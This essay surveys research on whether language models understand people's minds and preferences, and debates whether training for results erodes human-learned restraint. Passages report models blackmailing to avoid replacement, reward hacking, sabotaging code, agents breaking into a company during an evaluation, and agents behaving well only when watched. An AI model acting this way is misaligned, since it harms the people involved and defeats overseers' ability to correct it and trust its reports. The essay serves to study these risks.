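Early tests of theory of mind in language models relied heavily on stories about false beliefs. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. A reader with theory of mind should expect her to believe that the bag contains chocolate. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave models 40 such tasks. GPT-4 solved about three quarters of them, roughly as many as six-year-old children, and he suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously.

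In 2023 the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories. In one, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the label. Apparently it had learned how these stories usually go but was not tracking what Sam could see.

Other researchers then searched for difficult stories automatically. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored slightly above chance on ExploreToM, a test built this way. Further training on similar stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. This suggests that the models could learn the task, but it doesn't show that they would track beliefs equally well in an unfamiliar setting.

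More recent models do much better on written tests. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task, with 8,513 items in Chinese and English. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Models of the Llama-2 generation scored between 45 and 55 per cent, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80. Most results on emotions, desires and non-literal language were between 80 and 95 per cent.

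On questions about what another person can perceive, the median score was about 20 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, so the models may have been biased towards particular wrong answers. Scores on questions about desires were also uneven. The models averaged about 95 per cent on a task about several people's desires, but about 60 per cent on the "yummy-yucky" task. In the 1997 experiment behind that task, an adult showed delight at broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asked a toddler for some food. Most 18-month-olds offered broccoli, but most 14-month-olds offered the crackers they preferred themselves. The model averages include some weak systems from 2023, such as Llama-2-7B, which scored below 20 per cent on the yummy-yucky task.

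Answering questions about a story is easier than using the answers. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model had to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one copy is told that it is a baker and the other that it is a carpenter, and the words are "bread", "saw", "table" and "time". The best choice depends on who knows what:

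| What the players know | Best shared choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | "table" | It has some connection with both jobs |
| Only the baker knows the other's job | "saw" | The carpenter has no reason to think of bread |
| Neither knows the other's job | "time" | It is a common word that favours neither job |

Both players also know which of these situations they are in. Two players choosing at random would both pick the best word one time in 16. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other 13 models succeeded about 20 to 30 per cent of the time in the second, often because the player with more information didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini did poorly unless prompted to consider what the other player knew.

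A common mistake in the written reasoning was to treat private knowledge as shared. The self-other overlap training in the previous section reduced differences between how a model processed itself and another. Here, too little difference between self and other made the models worse at understanding each other. Gemini's result should be read with some caution because the same model generated the scenarios and most of its competitors were much smaller.

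### How well models predict people's preferences

A model can learn that people generally dislike pain and still predict a particular person's choices badly. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict the way groups of people answer questions about moral dilemmas, economic choices and other matters. A score of 100 means the model predicted the exact proportion of people giving each answer, and 0 means it did no better than assuming every answer was equally common. If 70 per cent of people would divert a runaway train and a model predicts 58 per cent, it scores about 40, because its prediction covers 8 of the 20 points between an even split and the true figure.

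The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, and scores had a correlation of 0.939 with results on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. This supports the idea that models learn about people as they become more capable, although the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Models did worst on religious and ideological groups.

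Newer models still make people look too similar. *BehaviorBench* (2026) ranks Claude Opus 5 first of 20 models at predicting individuals and Gemini 3.1 Pro first at predicting the spread of answers. But Gemini's answers varied only 70% as much as people's, and Opus 5's 53% as much.

The most thorough test of individual prediction used "digital twins", language models given detailed information about one real person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 1,784 people in 19 new studies with those of their twins, which were based on GPT-4.1. The participants had already answered over 500 questions on topics including personality, finances and reasoning. A perfect match has an accuracy of 1, and an answer one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 has an accuracy of 0.833.

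| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model, with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model, with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model, with the person's full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Without any personal information, the model closed about 28 per cent of the gap between random and perfect answers. Giving it more than 500 of the person's answers raised this only to 32 per cent. The detailed information helped the model rank people, for instance by their willingness to share an article, but the correlation was still low. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no clear improvement. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality, where models often keep their average error low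 by staying close to what is typical.

Some other tests gave higher figures. An earlier study based on two-hour interviews reported 85 per cent accuracy, measured against how consistently people repeated their own answers. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 matched people's own choices about 71 to 74 per cent of the time. These figures are hard to compare, because an easy question can produce a high match rate without much knowledge of the person. The 2026 study raises the question of which preferences a model should represent. When people's stated preferences and past choices led to different predictions, agents based on Claude were more likely than those based on GPT to follow the stated preferences.

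Models tend to err by portraying people too favourably. Peng's twins were more likely than their human counterparts to think others are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports a similar bias when models stand in for survey respondents and rate motives and character. A system could therefore learn what people approve of and still have a poor model of what they want.

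### Emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Tests of behaviour can't easily distinguish a represented emotion from a learned phrase. In April 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied the internals of one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. The model had to convey the emotion through actions, speech, thoughts and circumstances, without naming it or using a direct synonym.

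The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been apparent. (A token is a word or part of a word.) For each emotion, they calculated

emotion vector = average activation for that emotion − average activation across all emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories had in common, and a further step removes patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral conversations. The resulting vector is a direction in the model's activations, and activity along it indicates how strongly the model represents that concept.

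The vectors responded to meaning as well as to words. In one message, a user felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" vector increased. The model evidently combined the dose with the rest of the message and represented the danger, rather than just matching the user's cheerful mood.

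Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors were related to the model's choices. They gave it 64 activities in pairs, asked which it preferred, and converted the answers into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when reading about them activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (a correlation of 0.71), and lower when it activated the "hostile" vector more strongly (−0.74).

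A correlation could arise because both the emotion and the choice depend on something else, such as whether an activity is harmful. So the researchers used a method called *steering*, adding an emotion vector to the activations while the model read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo formula, an activity previously chosen half the time over another would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after the "blissful" increase and 15 per cent after the "hostile" decrease. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85).

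The experiment measured the model's preferences about its own activities, not how much weight it gives to human preferences. Fraud may have scored low because the model is concerned for elderly people, or because it learned that an assistant refuses such requests.

### Whose emotion does the model represent?

In another test, the researchers wrote twelve messages that implied different emotions without naming them. One user's daughter had taken her first steps, another's dog had died, and a third had an intruder trying to break in. Just before the model replied, the vector for the matching emotion was usually active, and the "loving" vector was active in all twelve. Sofroniew and colleagues connect this with the model's tendency to reply empathetically.

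They then used eight messages in which the user's emotional state should differ from the reply's, to separate the two. In one, the user had ignored chest pains for weeks and was sure they were nothing. Activity at the end of the users' messages was only weakly related to activity just before the replies (r = 0.11), and "loving" activity rose between the two points in every case. Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content well (r = 0.87).

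The model also used different directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other person's. The two sets were nearly at right angles, so activity along one was a poor guide to activity along the other. Both sets applied to the user and the assistant alike, and the same "speaker" directions also worked for characters called Person 1 and Person 2.

This fits part of Millidge's account, in which an efficient world model learns a concept once and applies it to everyone. It also fits Byrnes's point that such a model has to keep track of who is who. But it doesn't show affective sharing, because a model could use the same machinery for the user's fear and the assistant's fear without the first ever causing the second. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state of the assistant's own.

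### When the concepts change what the model does

Sofroniew's group also returned to Anthropic's blackmail scenario, using an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished one recognised the test so readily that it didn't blackmail anybody. In the variant they examined most closely, the executive having the affair was in charge of replacing the model with another system.

| Change to the model's activations | Blackmail rate |
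|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate", or towards "calm" | 0% |

Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect didn't depend simply on whether an emotion was pleasant. Strong steering towards "angry" sometimes made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

A second experiment tested for *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. The model had to write programs for which no honest solution could pass all the tests. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers steered it away from "desperate", and about 70 per cent of the time when they steered it towards "desperate". In some of these cases, the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical while it cheated.

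Steering towards "loving" also had a drawback. A user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters and was now afraid to paint. The unsteered model gently explained the role of coincidence and suggested a test. The steered model praised the user's gift and encouraged the belief. A strong representation of love can therefore make a reply warmer without making it better for the user. Concern would have required some attention to how the belief was affecting them.

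### Are these emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues call the effects "functional emotions", patterns of behaviour modelled on those of a person with the emotion. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor whose idea of a character's feelings affects the performance. The researchers don't claim the model feels anything. They warn that the vectors come from artificial stories and may still reflect the stories' peculiarities, that other mechanisms also contribute to blackmail and cheating, and that their methods could have missed a persistent emotional state.

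In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (June 2026), the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross argued that even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. Emotions, they say, have two main functions, which are to help an animal interpret a situation and to reorganise how it deals with it. When a person is frightened, for example, their attention narrows, they make decisions faster and their body prepares to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude shows something like the first function. They think the second is missing, because the network performs the same fixed sequence of calculations whatever emotion it represents. They also note that human emotions don't have consistent signatures in the brain, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like the meaning of a word than like fear.

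Researchers could partly test the claim about reorganisation. The order of calculations in the network is fixed, but how much each word influences the next depends on the context, and steering changed what the model did over long stretches of reasoning. Researchers could check whether steering a model towards "afraid" makes it concentrate on threats and keep doing so. Goldenberg and Gross ran no such experiment, but they say such evidence would count in favour of emotions in a language model.

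Much of this dispute doesn't matter for cognitive empathy. Even if Claude has learned only what emotions mean and how they affect people, that knowledge is what it needs to understand an unhappy user. The critique is a stronger objection to calling the vectors affective sharing.

### Knowing, using and wanting

The claim that a system "models human preferences" can be confused with two stronger claims. An assistant that arranges meetings might *represent* that a woman with a bad back wants to avoid standing. It might also *act on* that representation by booking a room with good chairs. And her comfort might be part of its *goal*, in which case it would book the room even if doing so helped with nothing else it was pursuing.

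Prediction tests provide evidence about what a system represents. To show that the system acts on a representation, researchers can change the representation and see whether behaviour changes, as Sofroniew's group did with emotion concepts. Such a change still wouldn't show whether the system uses what it represents about people to help or harm them. A blackmailer, for example, needs to represent his victim's wish for secrecy correctly for his threat to work.

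Evidence about a model's goals has to come from cases where helping a person conflicts with something else. In ManagerBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro almost stopped avoiding harm to people when told that only the goal mattered, although the options were the same. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed, which is better evidence of a stable aim, though it was also cautious about damaging furniture.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

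Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave a well-known account of this gap in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013). He was answering people who thought a superintelligence could not misunderstand a request. They argued that an AI clever enough to take over the world would also know that "make people happy" doesn't mean drugging them, so programmers could simply tell it to do what they mean.

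Bensinger's reply turns on when the system acquires its goal:

1. A system does what people mean only if its criteria for decisions include doing so.
2. Programmers have to put those criteria into an early system, which is too simple to understand what people mean.
3. If they get the criteria wrong, the system may later become clever enough to recognise the mistake.
4. By then it judges everything by the mistaken criteria, including any proposal to correct them.

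At that stage the system knows exactly what its makers wanted, but only as another fact about the world, so better understanding doesn't correct a bad goal. The wire mill, for example, would be no safer if it could predict the townspeople's objections word for word.

Language models change the second step, since pretraining has already taught them a good deal about people. Developers can try to connect later training to concepts the network already has, instead of defining human welfare for a program that has no concept of it. Bensinger's first step remains, because the connection still has to form.

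### Barnett's argument and the replies

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 had made one part of the problem much easier. He referred to a talk in which Nate Soares used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. A broom that scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one will flood the workshop to make sure the cauldron is full. A score that matched the apprentice's real preferences would also subtract points for a flood, many more for a death, and so on through a very long list that nobody knows how to write.

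Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already judge such outcomes about as sensibly as an ordinary person. Anyone could describe the flooded workshop to it and ask whether the result was acceptable. Bensinger had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values internally. Barnett was making the further claim that people could get the model's judgement out in a usable form, and could in principle make it another system's objective. He thought that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had earlier treated getting a usable judgement out as a major difficulty and should acknowledge the progress.

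Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread them. They had expected a capable AI to be able to predict human judgements, and had always thought the hard part was making it pursue them. Barnett agreed that making an AI care was a separate and unsolved problem, but maintained that specifying what it should care about had once been a problem too. Bensinger's second step partly supports Barnett, since it depends on programmers having no adequate account of human wishes to put into an early system.

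The prediction studies suggest that Barnett's judge would be most reliable about things nearly everyone agrees on, such as not flooding the workshop or killing the apprentice. It would be much less reliable about whether a particular woman would prefer sympathy or privacy, and it could mistake a socially approved answer for her own.

A more serious objection is that a powerful agent searching for plans the judge will like may choose one the judge has misjudged. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is terrible but the judge rates it as excellent. Someone who asks about ten ordinary plans has about a 1 per cent chance of meeting such an error. An optimiser that examines a million plans will meet about 1,000 of them, and if they score higher than the good plans, it will choose one. Human judges make mistakes too, so Barnett's comparison with ordinary people doesn't remove this problem. Limiting the search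 or having people check the chosen plan would help, but the optimiser's own goal would give it no reason to do either.

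## Whether training for results preserves what was learned from people

Pretraining gives a language model human habits as well as knowledge about people. If the model continues a conversation as a decent colleague would, it will usually refuse to cheat or threaten anyone. Developers then train it further to produce results, such as code that passes its tests. A system that pursued results hard enough might keep all its knowledge about people but lose those human habits.

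### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that learned rewards make an agent care about others by default, thinks this loss is what we should expect. He set out his reasons in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. ASI is artificial superintelligence. By a ruthless sociopath he means an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its ends, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. The argument has four premises:

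1. An AI that can build companies or invent new sciences is not acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. Either it imitates skilled people, or it searches for whatever achieves its goal.
2. Imitation passes on human restraint, because most of the people it copies are not ruthless.
3. Search does not pass it on. It favours any action that works, unless programmers prevent this by some method that nobody has found yet.
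4. Superintelligence has to go far beyond anything in human data, and only search can do that.

Byrnes concludes that a superintelligence will be ruthless by default. He accepts that today's language models are not ruthless, because he thinks they get nearly all their abilities from pretraining. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that plans and learns from reward, as he thinks the brain does. If developers instead build superintelligence by extending language models, he thinks they will have to add so much search that it too will be ruthless by default.

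Several readers asked why there should be only two sources of ability. Byrnes replied that he would probably have heard of any other approach that could plausibly reach superintelligence. His not having heard of one is reasonable evidence about current research, but much weaker evidence about what is possible. One reader pointed out that people learn a great deal from surprise, which involves neither copying anyone nor pursuing a goal. But surprise mainly improves an agent's world model, and the agent still needs some way to choose its actions.

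A bigger problem with the first premise is that a system can use both sources at once, as language models already do. Much therefore depends on how the two interact.

### What imitation passes on

Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, shares some of Byrnes's confidence in imitation. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments that they would. But avoiding extinction is a low standard, because people do terrible things to one another without wiping themselves out.

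Some of Byrnes's readers made this point with examples such as factory farming and colonial rule in the Congo. He answered that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not a ruthless sociopath, though he agreed that an AI with that character might still treat people callously. To show that human concern is real, he imagined a retired nurse alone in a blizzard with her dying daughter. Nobody will know what she does, yet he expects more than 90 per cent of people in her place to comfort the daughter. A model that imitated people perfectly might therefore inherit both real concern and the human habit of reserving most of it for those close to us.

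Human text also includes the words of people with no restraint, and a model learns to imitate them too. A small amount of further training can change which kind of person the model resembles. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of the experiment in which researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, then steered it towards honesty in two ways.

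| Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers | Score on a test of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| After the training | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| After the training, with steering | 24.2% or 20.8% | 79.4% or 74.6% |

The honesty vector that the researchers had extracted from the original model still worked in the retrained one, so the training had not erased the model's representation of honesty. The training seems to have reduced that representation's influence on the answers, which is the gap between knowing and wanting that Bensinger described.

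This experiment counts against a simple reading of Byrnes's second premise, because the model lost much of its restraint by learning from bad examples rather than by searching for whatever achieved a goal. A model learns restraint by imitation only if the examples show it, and a narrow set of bad examples can outweigh many good ones.

The damage is uneven and seems to depend partly on what the model learned earlier. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models' internal activity on test questions before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

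### Whether search has to be ruthless

Byrnes bases his third premise largely on experience with older AI systems that planned or learned from reward. Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, gave a simple example when he interviewed Byrnes in 2026. A robot scores points by pushing boxes to a finish line while a person nearby holds a stop button. The robot searches through possible routes and finds that running the person over raises its score, because nobody can then stop it. It does this without any hostility toward the person, and no designer made it hostile.

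Byrnes calls such methods "ruthless-ifiers" because they can turn a harmless-sounding aim into a dangerous one. For example, if lying is bad because it brings a penalty, the search learns to avoid getting caught.

People are the obvious counterexample, since they plan and learn from reward well enough to have built a civilisation, and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to innate social rewards that he thinks evolution gave us. His premise therefore applies only to systems that don't have something similar built in. He says only that a solution "probably exists", because he can't rule out that a kind mind needs a human body and a childhood among other people.

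One reader thought that developers could apply the kind of pressure that made humans trustworthy, without copying the brain's circuits. Other AI systems of equal ability could judge whether an agent was being deceptive, and their verdicts would form part of its reward. Suppose a betrayal gains the agent 1 unit if it goes unnoticed and costs 9 if it doesn't. If overseers catch a fraction q of betrayals, the average gain is

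(1 − q) − 9q = 1 − 10q

Betrayal then loses on average once overseers catch more than one in ten attempts. The reader added that a person who only pretended to care about his friends would have to keep up two stories, and that others would usually notice the pretence.

Byrnes doubts that two stories are hard to maintain. We can discuss a television character and the actor who plays her in the same conversation, and he thinks lying tires most of us emotionally, not intellectually. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't tell when anyone is checking. If q is 0.5 under observation and 0.01 elsewhere, the average gains are −4 and 0.9 respectively, so a single-goal optimiser that could tell the two cases apart would behave well only under observation. The reader expects overseers to inspect an AI's internal workings and test it in many invented situations. Byrnes replies that training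 an AI against what such inspections find would teach it to hide its thoughts. Neither has evidence about systems much more capable than people, so this part of the dispute is unresolved.

### A penalty for drifting from the original model

Developers often restrain the search when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. They subtract a penalty for *drift*, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty, and training aims to maximise

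average reward − β × drift

With the standard measure of drift, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best possible result has a simple form. For each action,

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we rescale the values to add up to 1. The old probability reflects what the model learned by imitation, and the other factor reflects what training for results adds.

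Suppose a model can act considerately or callously in a certain situation. It starts with a 1 per cent chance of acting callously, and doing so earns 1 unit more reward than acting considerately. The odds of the callous act start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

| β | Chance of the callous act after training |
|---|---|
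| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The model stays nearly as considerate as it was under a strong penalty but becomes almost entirely callous under a weak one, even though the human data and the rewards are the same. Increasing the extra reward for callousness has the same effect as weakening the penalty. At β = 1, a callous act that earned 10 units more than a considerate one would also reach a probability of 99.6 per cent.

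If the two acts earn the same reward, the odds stay at 1 to 99 whatever β is. In this idealised case, training for results preserves the consideration a model learned from people when being considerate loses no reward, but erodes it when callousness earns more. Byrnes is right that enough optimisation can overwhelm what the model learned, but the search can still start from that learning.

The formula treats each situation separately, but a real network uses the same weights (its adjustable numbers) in all of them. Training in one situation can therefore change behaviour in another where the reward gave no reason for a change. Emergent misalignment is a harmful example, and the open model OLMo-3 may be a more encouraging one.

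### Instrumental reasoning in OLMo-3

Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 items cover six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted actions, which might each be useful for many different goals. In one item, an AI is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend. The task is to describe the AI's plans, including any steps people might not immediately notice.

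Models from different companies differ in much besides reinforcement learning, so comparisons between them are hard to interpret. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this problem by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers had released versions saved at many stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate written examples, then trained on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and finally went through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

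GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and Alparslan's team counted a score of at least 0.5 as instrumental reasoning. The table shows five of the 16 versions they tested.

| Stage of training | Items with instrumental reasoning | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After training on preferred answers | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
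| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The final version had the lowest rate, whereas it should have had the highest if training for results steadily made models more ruthless. Most of the early rise also came before reinforcement learning began. The rate on a larger, 32-billion-parameter model also fell, from 35.5 per cent after imitation to 22.4 per cent at the end, though the researchers didn't test the stages in between.

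The peak at step 200 is the least reliable part of the result. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69 per cent of labels on average and 88 per cent for the final version, but only 55 per cent at the peak. GPT-4o marked 46 per cent of responses at the peak as instrumental, so a judge answering at random would have agreed with it 46 to 54 per cent of the time.

The overall decline has better support. Thirteen items that produced instrumental reasoning at the first stage no longer did in the final version, while 3 others newly did. If each of these 16 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for the decline (0.015 and 0.03 in one, 0.009 and 0.02 in the other), but all four are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

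The decline might mean less than it seems. Alparslan and colleagues cut every response off at 1,024 tokens. If later versions reasoned at greater length, fewer of their responses would have reached a decision before the cut-off, which alone could lower the rate. The researchers also note that the model may have become less likely to express such reasoning without losing whatever produced it.

A reward for correct mathematics gives a model little reason to resist shutdown or deceive anyone, so the drift formula predicts that its tendency to do so would stay about the same. The tendency fell instead, which suggests that training on checkable tasks can also change other behaviour in harmless ways, perhaps by narrowing the range of the model's responses. We can't infer from this result what would happen if deception earned more reward.

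### When cheating earns reward

Reward hacking is a closer test of Byrnes's third premise because the unwanted behaviour does get more reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared training runs on mathematical problems in which models learned to cheat with runs in which they did not. The direction of the weight changes shifted considerably more in the runs with cheating. When the researchers confined the changes to directions typical of runs without cheating, the models took longer to discover the shortcuts and did better at the real task. This method limits changes to the weights, whereas the drift penalty limits changes in what the model is likely to do. The delay is only useful if developers stop training before the model learns to cheat.

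In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in other situations, for example by sabotaging research code. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

The instruction didn't change which programs earned reward, so reward alone can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat are often dishonest in other ways, while people who exploit a loophole with permission usually aren't. Training for reward led the model to cheat, but what it had learned about cheaters seems to have determined how far the bad behaviour spread.

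METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly motivated to learn how the evaluation scored them.

### How much ability comes from reinforcement learning

Byrnes can accept evidence of good behaviour in current models because he thinks reinforcement learning has added only a little to what they learned in pretraining. In his interview with Liron, he pointed out that pretraining corrects a model at every word, whereas reinforcement learning may provide only a single verdict of right or wrong after a long attempt at a task. The same amount of computing power could therefore change a model much less in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

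He also cited a study comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Given a thousand attempts, the earlier model usually found the answer that the later model gave on its first. Raising an answer's chance from one in a thousand to near certainty takes about 10 bits of optimisation (log₂ 1,000). For pretraining, Byrnes put the figure at hundreds or thousands of bits, because a network with random weights would almost never produce a right answer. A chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰, for example, corresponds to about 332 bits.

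Even if these figures are right, a thin layer could greatly change how a model treats people. If training multiplied the odds of the callous act in the earlier example by a thousand, its probability would rise from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. A model could get nearly all its skill from imitating people and still lose its restraint wherever callousness earned reward.

The studies Byrnes relies on are also from 2025. A reader objected that developers now use proportionally more reinforcement learning, so the findings may soon be out of date. Byrnes warned that researchers outside the large companies may not know the latest methods used there. It is therefore quite uncertain whether the findings apply to the most capable models of 2026.

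Another reader asked Byrnes what would change his mind. He said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and got a model that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's written reasoning had become unrecognisable as any language and it still behaved well. He would perhaps be confused if reinforcement learning produced answers that the original model had only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of giving. He added that being confused would not necessarily mean changing his mind.

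### Imitating how people learn and invent

One objection to the fourth premise, that superintelligence needs search, is that people invented writing, algebra and industry, so a perfect imitator of people should be able to invent things too. One reader asked whether an AI could learn by imitation whatever process people use to invent, and also inherit their social instincts. If so, it could go far beyond its training data without becoming ruthless.

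Byrnes responded with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world, and the box is opened after the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would have created whole new fields of knowledge, but he thinks current language models would not, because they can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a subject but not the process of learning in between.

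Byrnes developed this claim in March 2026 in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Suppose a language model's network is trained to imitate another program that learns an Atari game from scratch over a million steps by changing its own weights. The network's weights are fixed after training, so it would have to reproduce all million steps of the program's learning in its temporary activations. He thinks this is impossible in practice, and that the only realistic way to get the result is to run the learning algorithm itself, which is no longer imitation.

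Some commenters thought that a model could get round this by writing notes for itself. Byrnes compares this to inventing linear algebra with a series of workers who have never seen any. Each worker reads the notes for an hour and then leaves, so nobody stays long enough to understand eigenvectors, however good the notes are. A commenter replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to how it reads, so that each new step started from a richer understanding. Byrnes predicts that a model trained on data with all linear algebra removed could not build on the subject from textbooks alone. This would be a good test, but he says nobody has run it.

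People in the industry are more hopeful about *continual learning*, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is not as difficult as it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. Even if they are right, the solution might involve the kind of search that Byrnes fears.

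### Whether good character would wear away

An AI that kept learning in the sealed box would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks that if it kept whatever seemed right, its mistakes would build up until it became less capable. If it kept whatever worked, each round of learning would replace a little more of what it had learned from people. For example, if each round replaced 5 per cent of what guides the model's behaviour, the share left from pretraining after 100 rounds would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

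One reader proposed continuing to train the AI's character throughout. If a tenth of every round went to character training, its share of all training would approach 10 per cent instead of disappearing. The reader thought such methods would more likely than not give us "nice AIs", but was less sure about superintelligence. They also pointed out that people interpret new experiences in the light of values they already hold, so learning often strengthens those values.

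Byrnes's own theory of human kindness makes this proposal more plausible than his pessimism suggests. He thinks people stay kind because innate social rewards keep operating throughout life, and regular character training might have a similar effect on an AI. But the training would have to reward actual concern for people, because an AI that searched for whatever scored well would learn to fake concern if only the appearance of it were rewarded.
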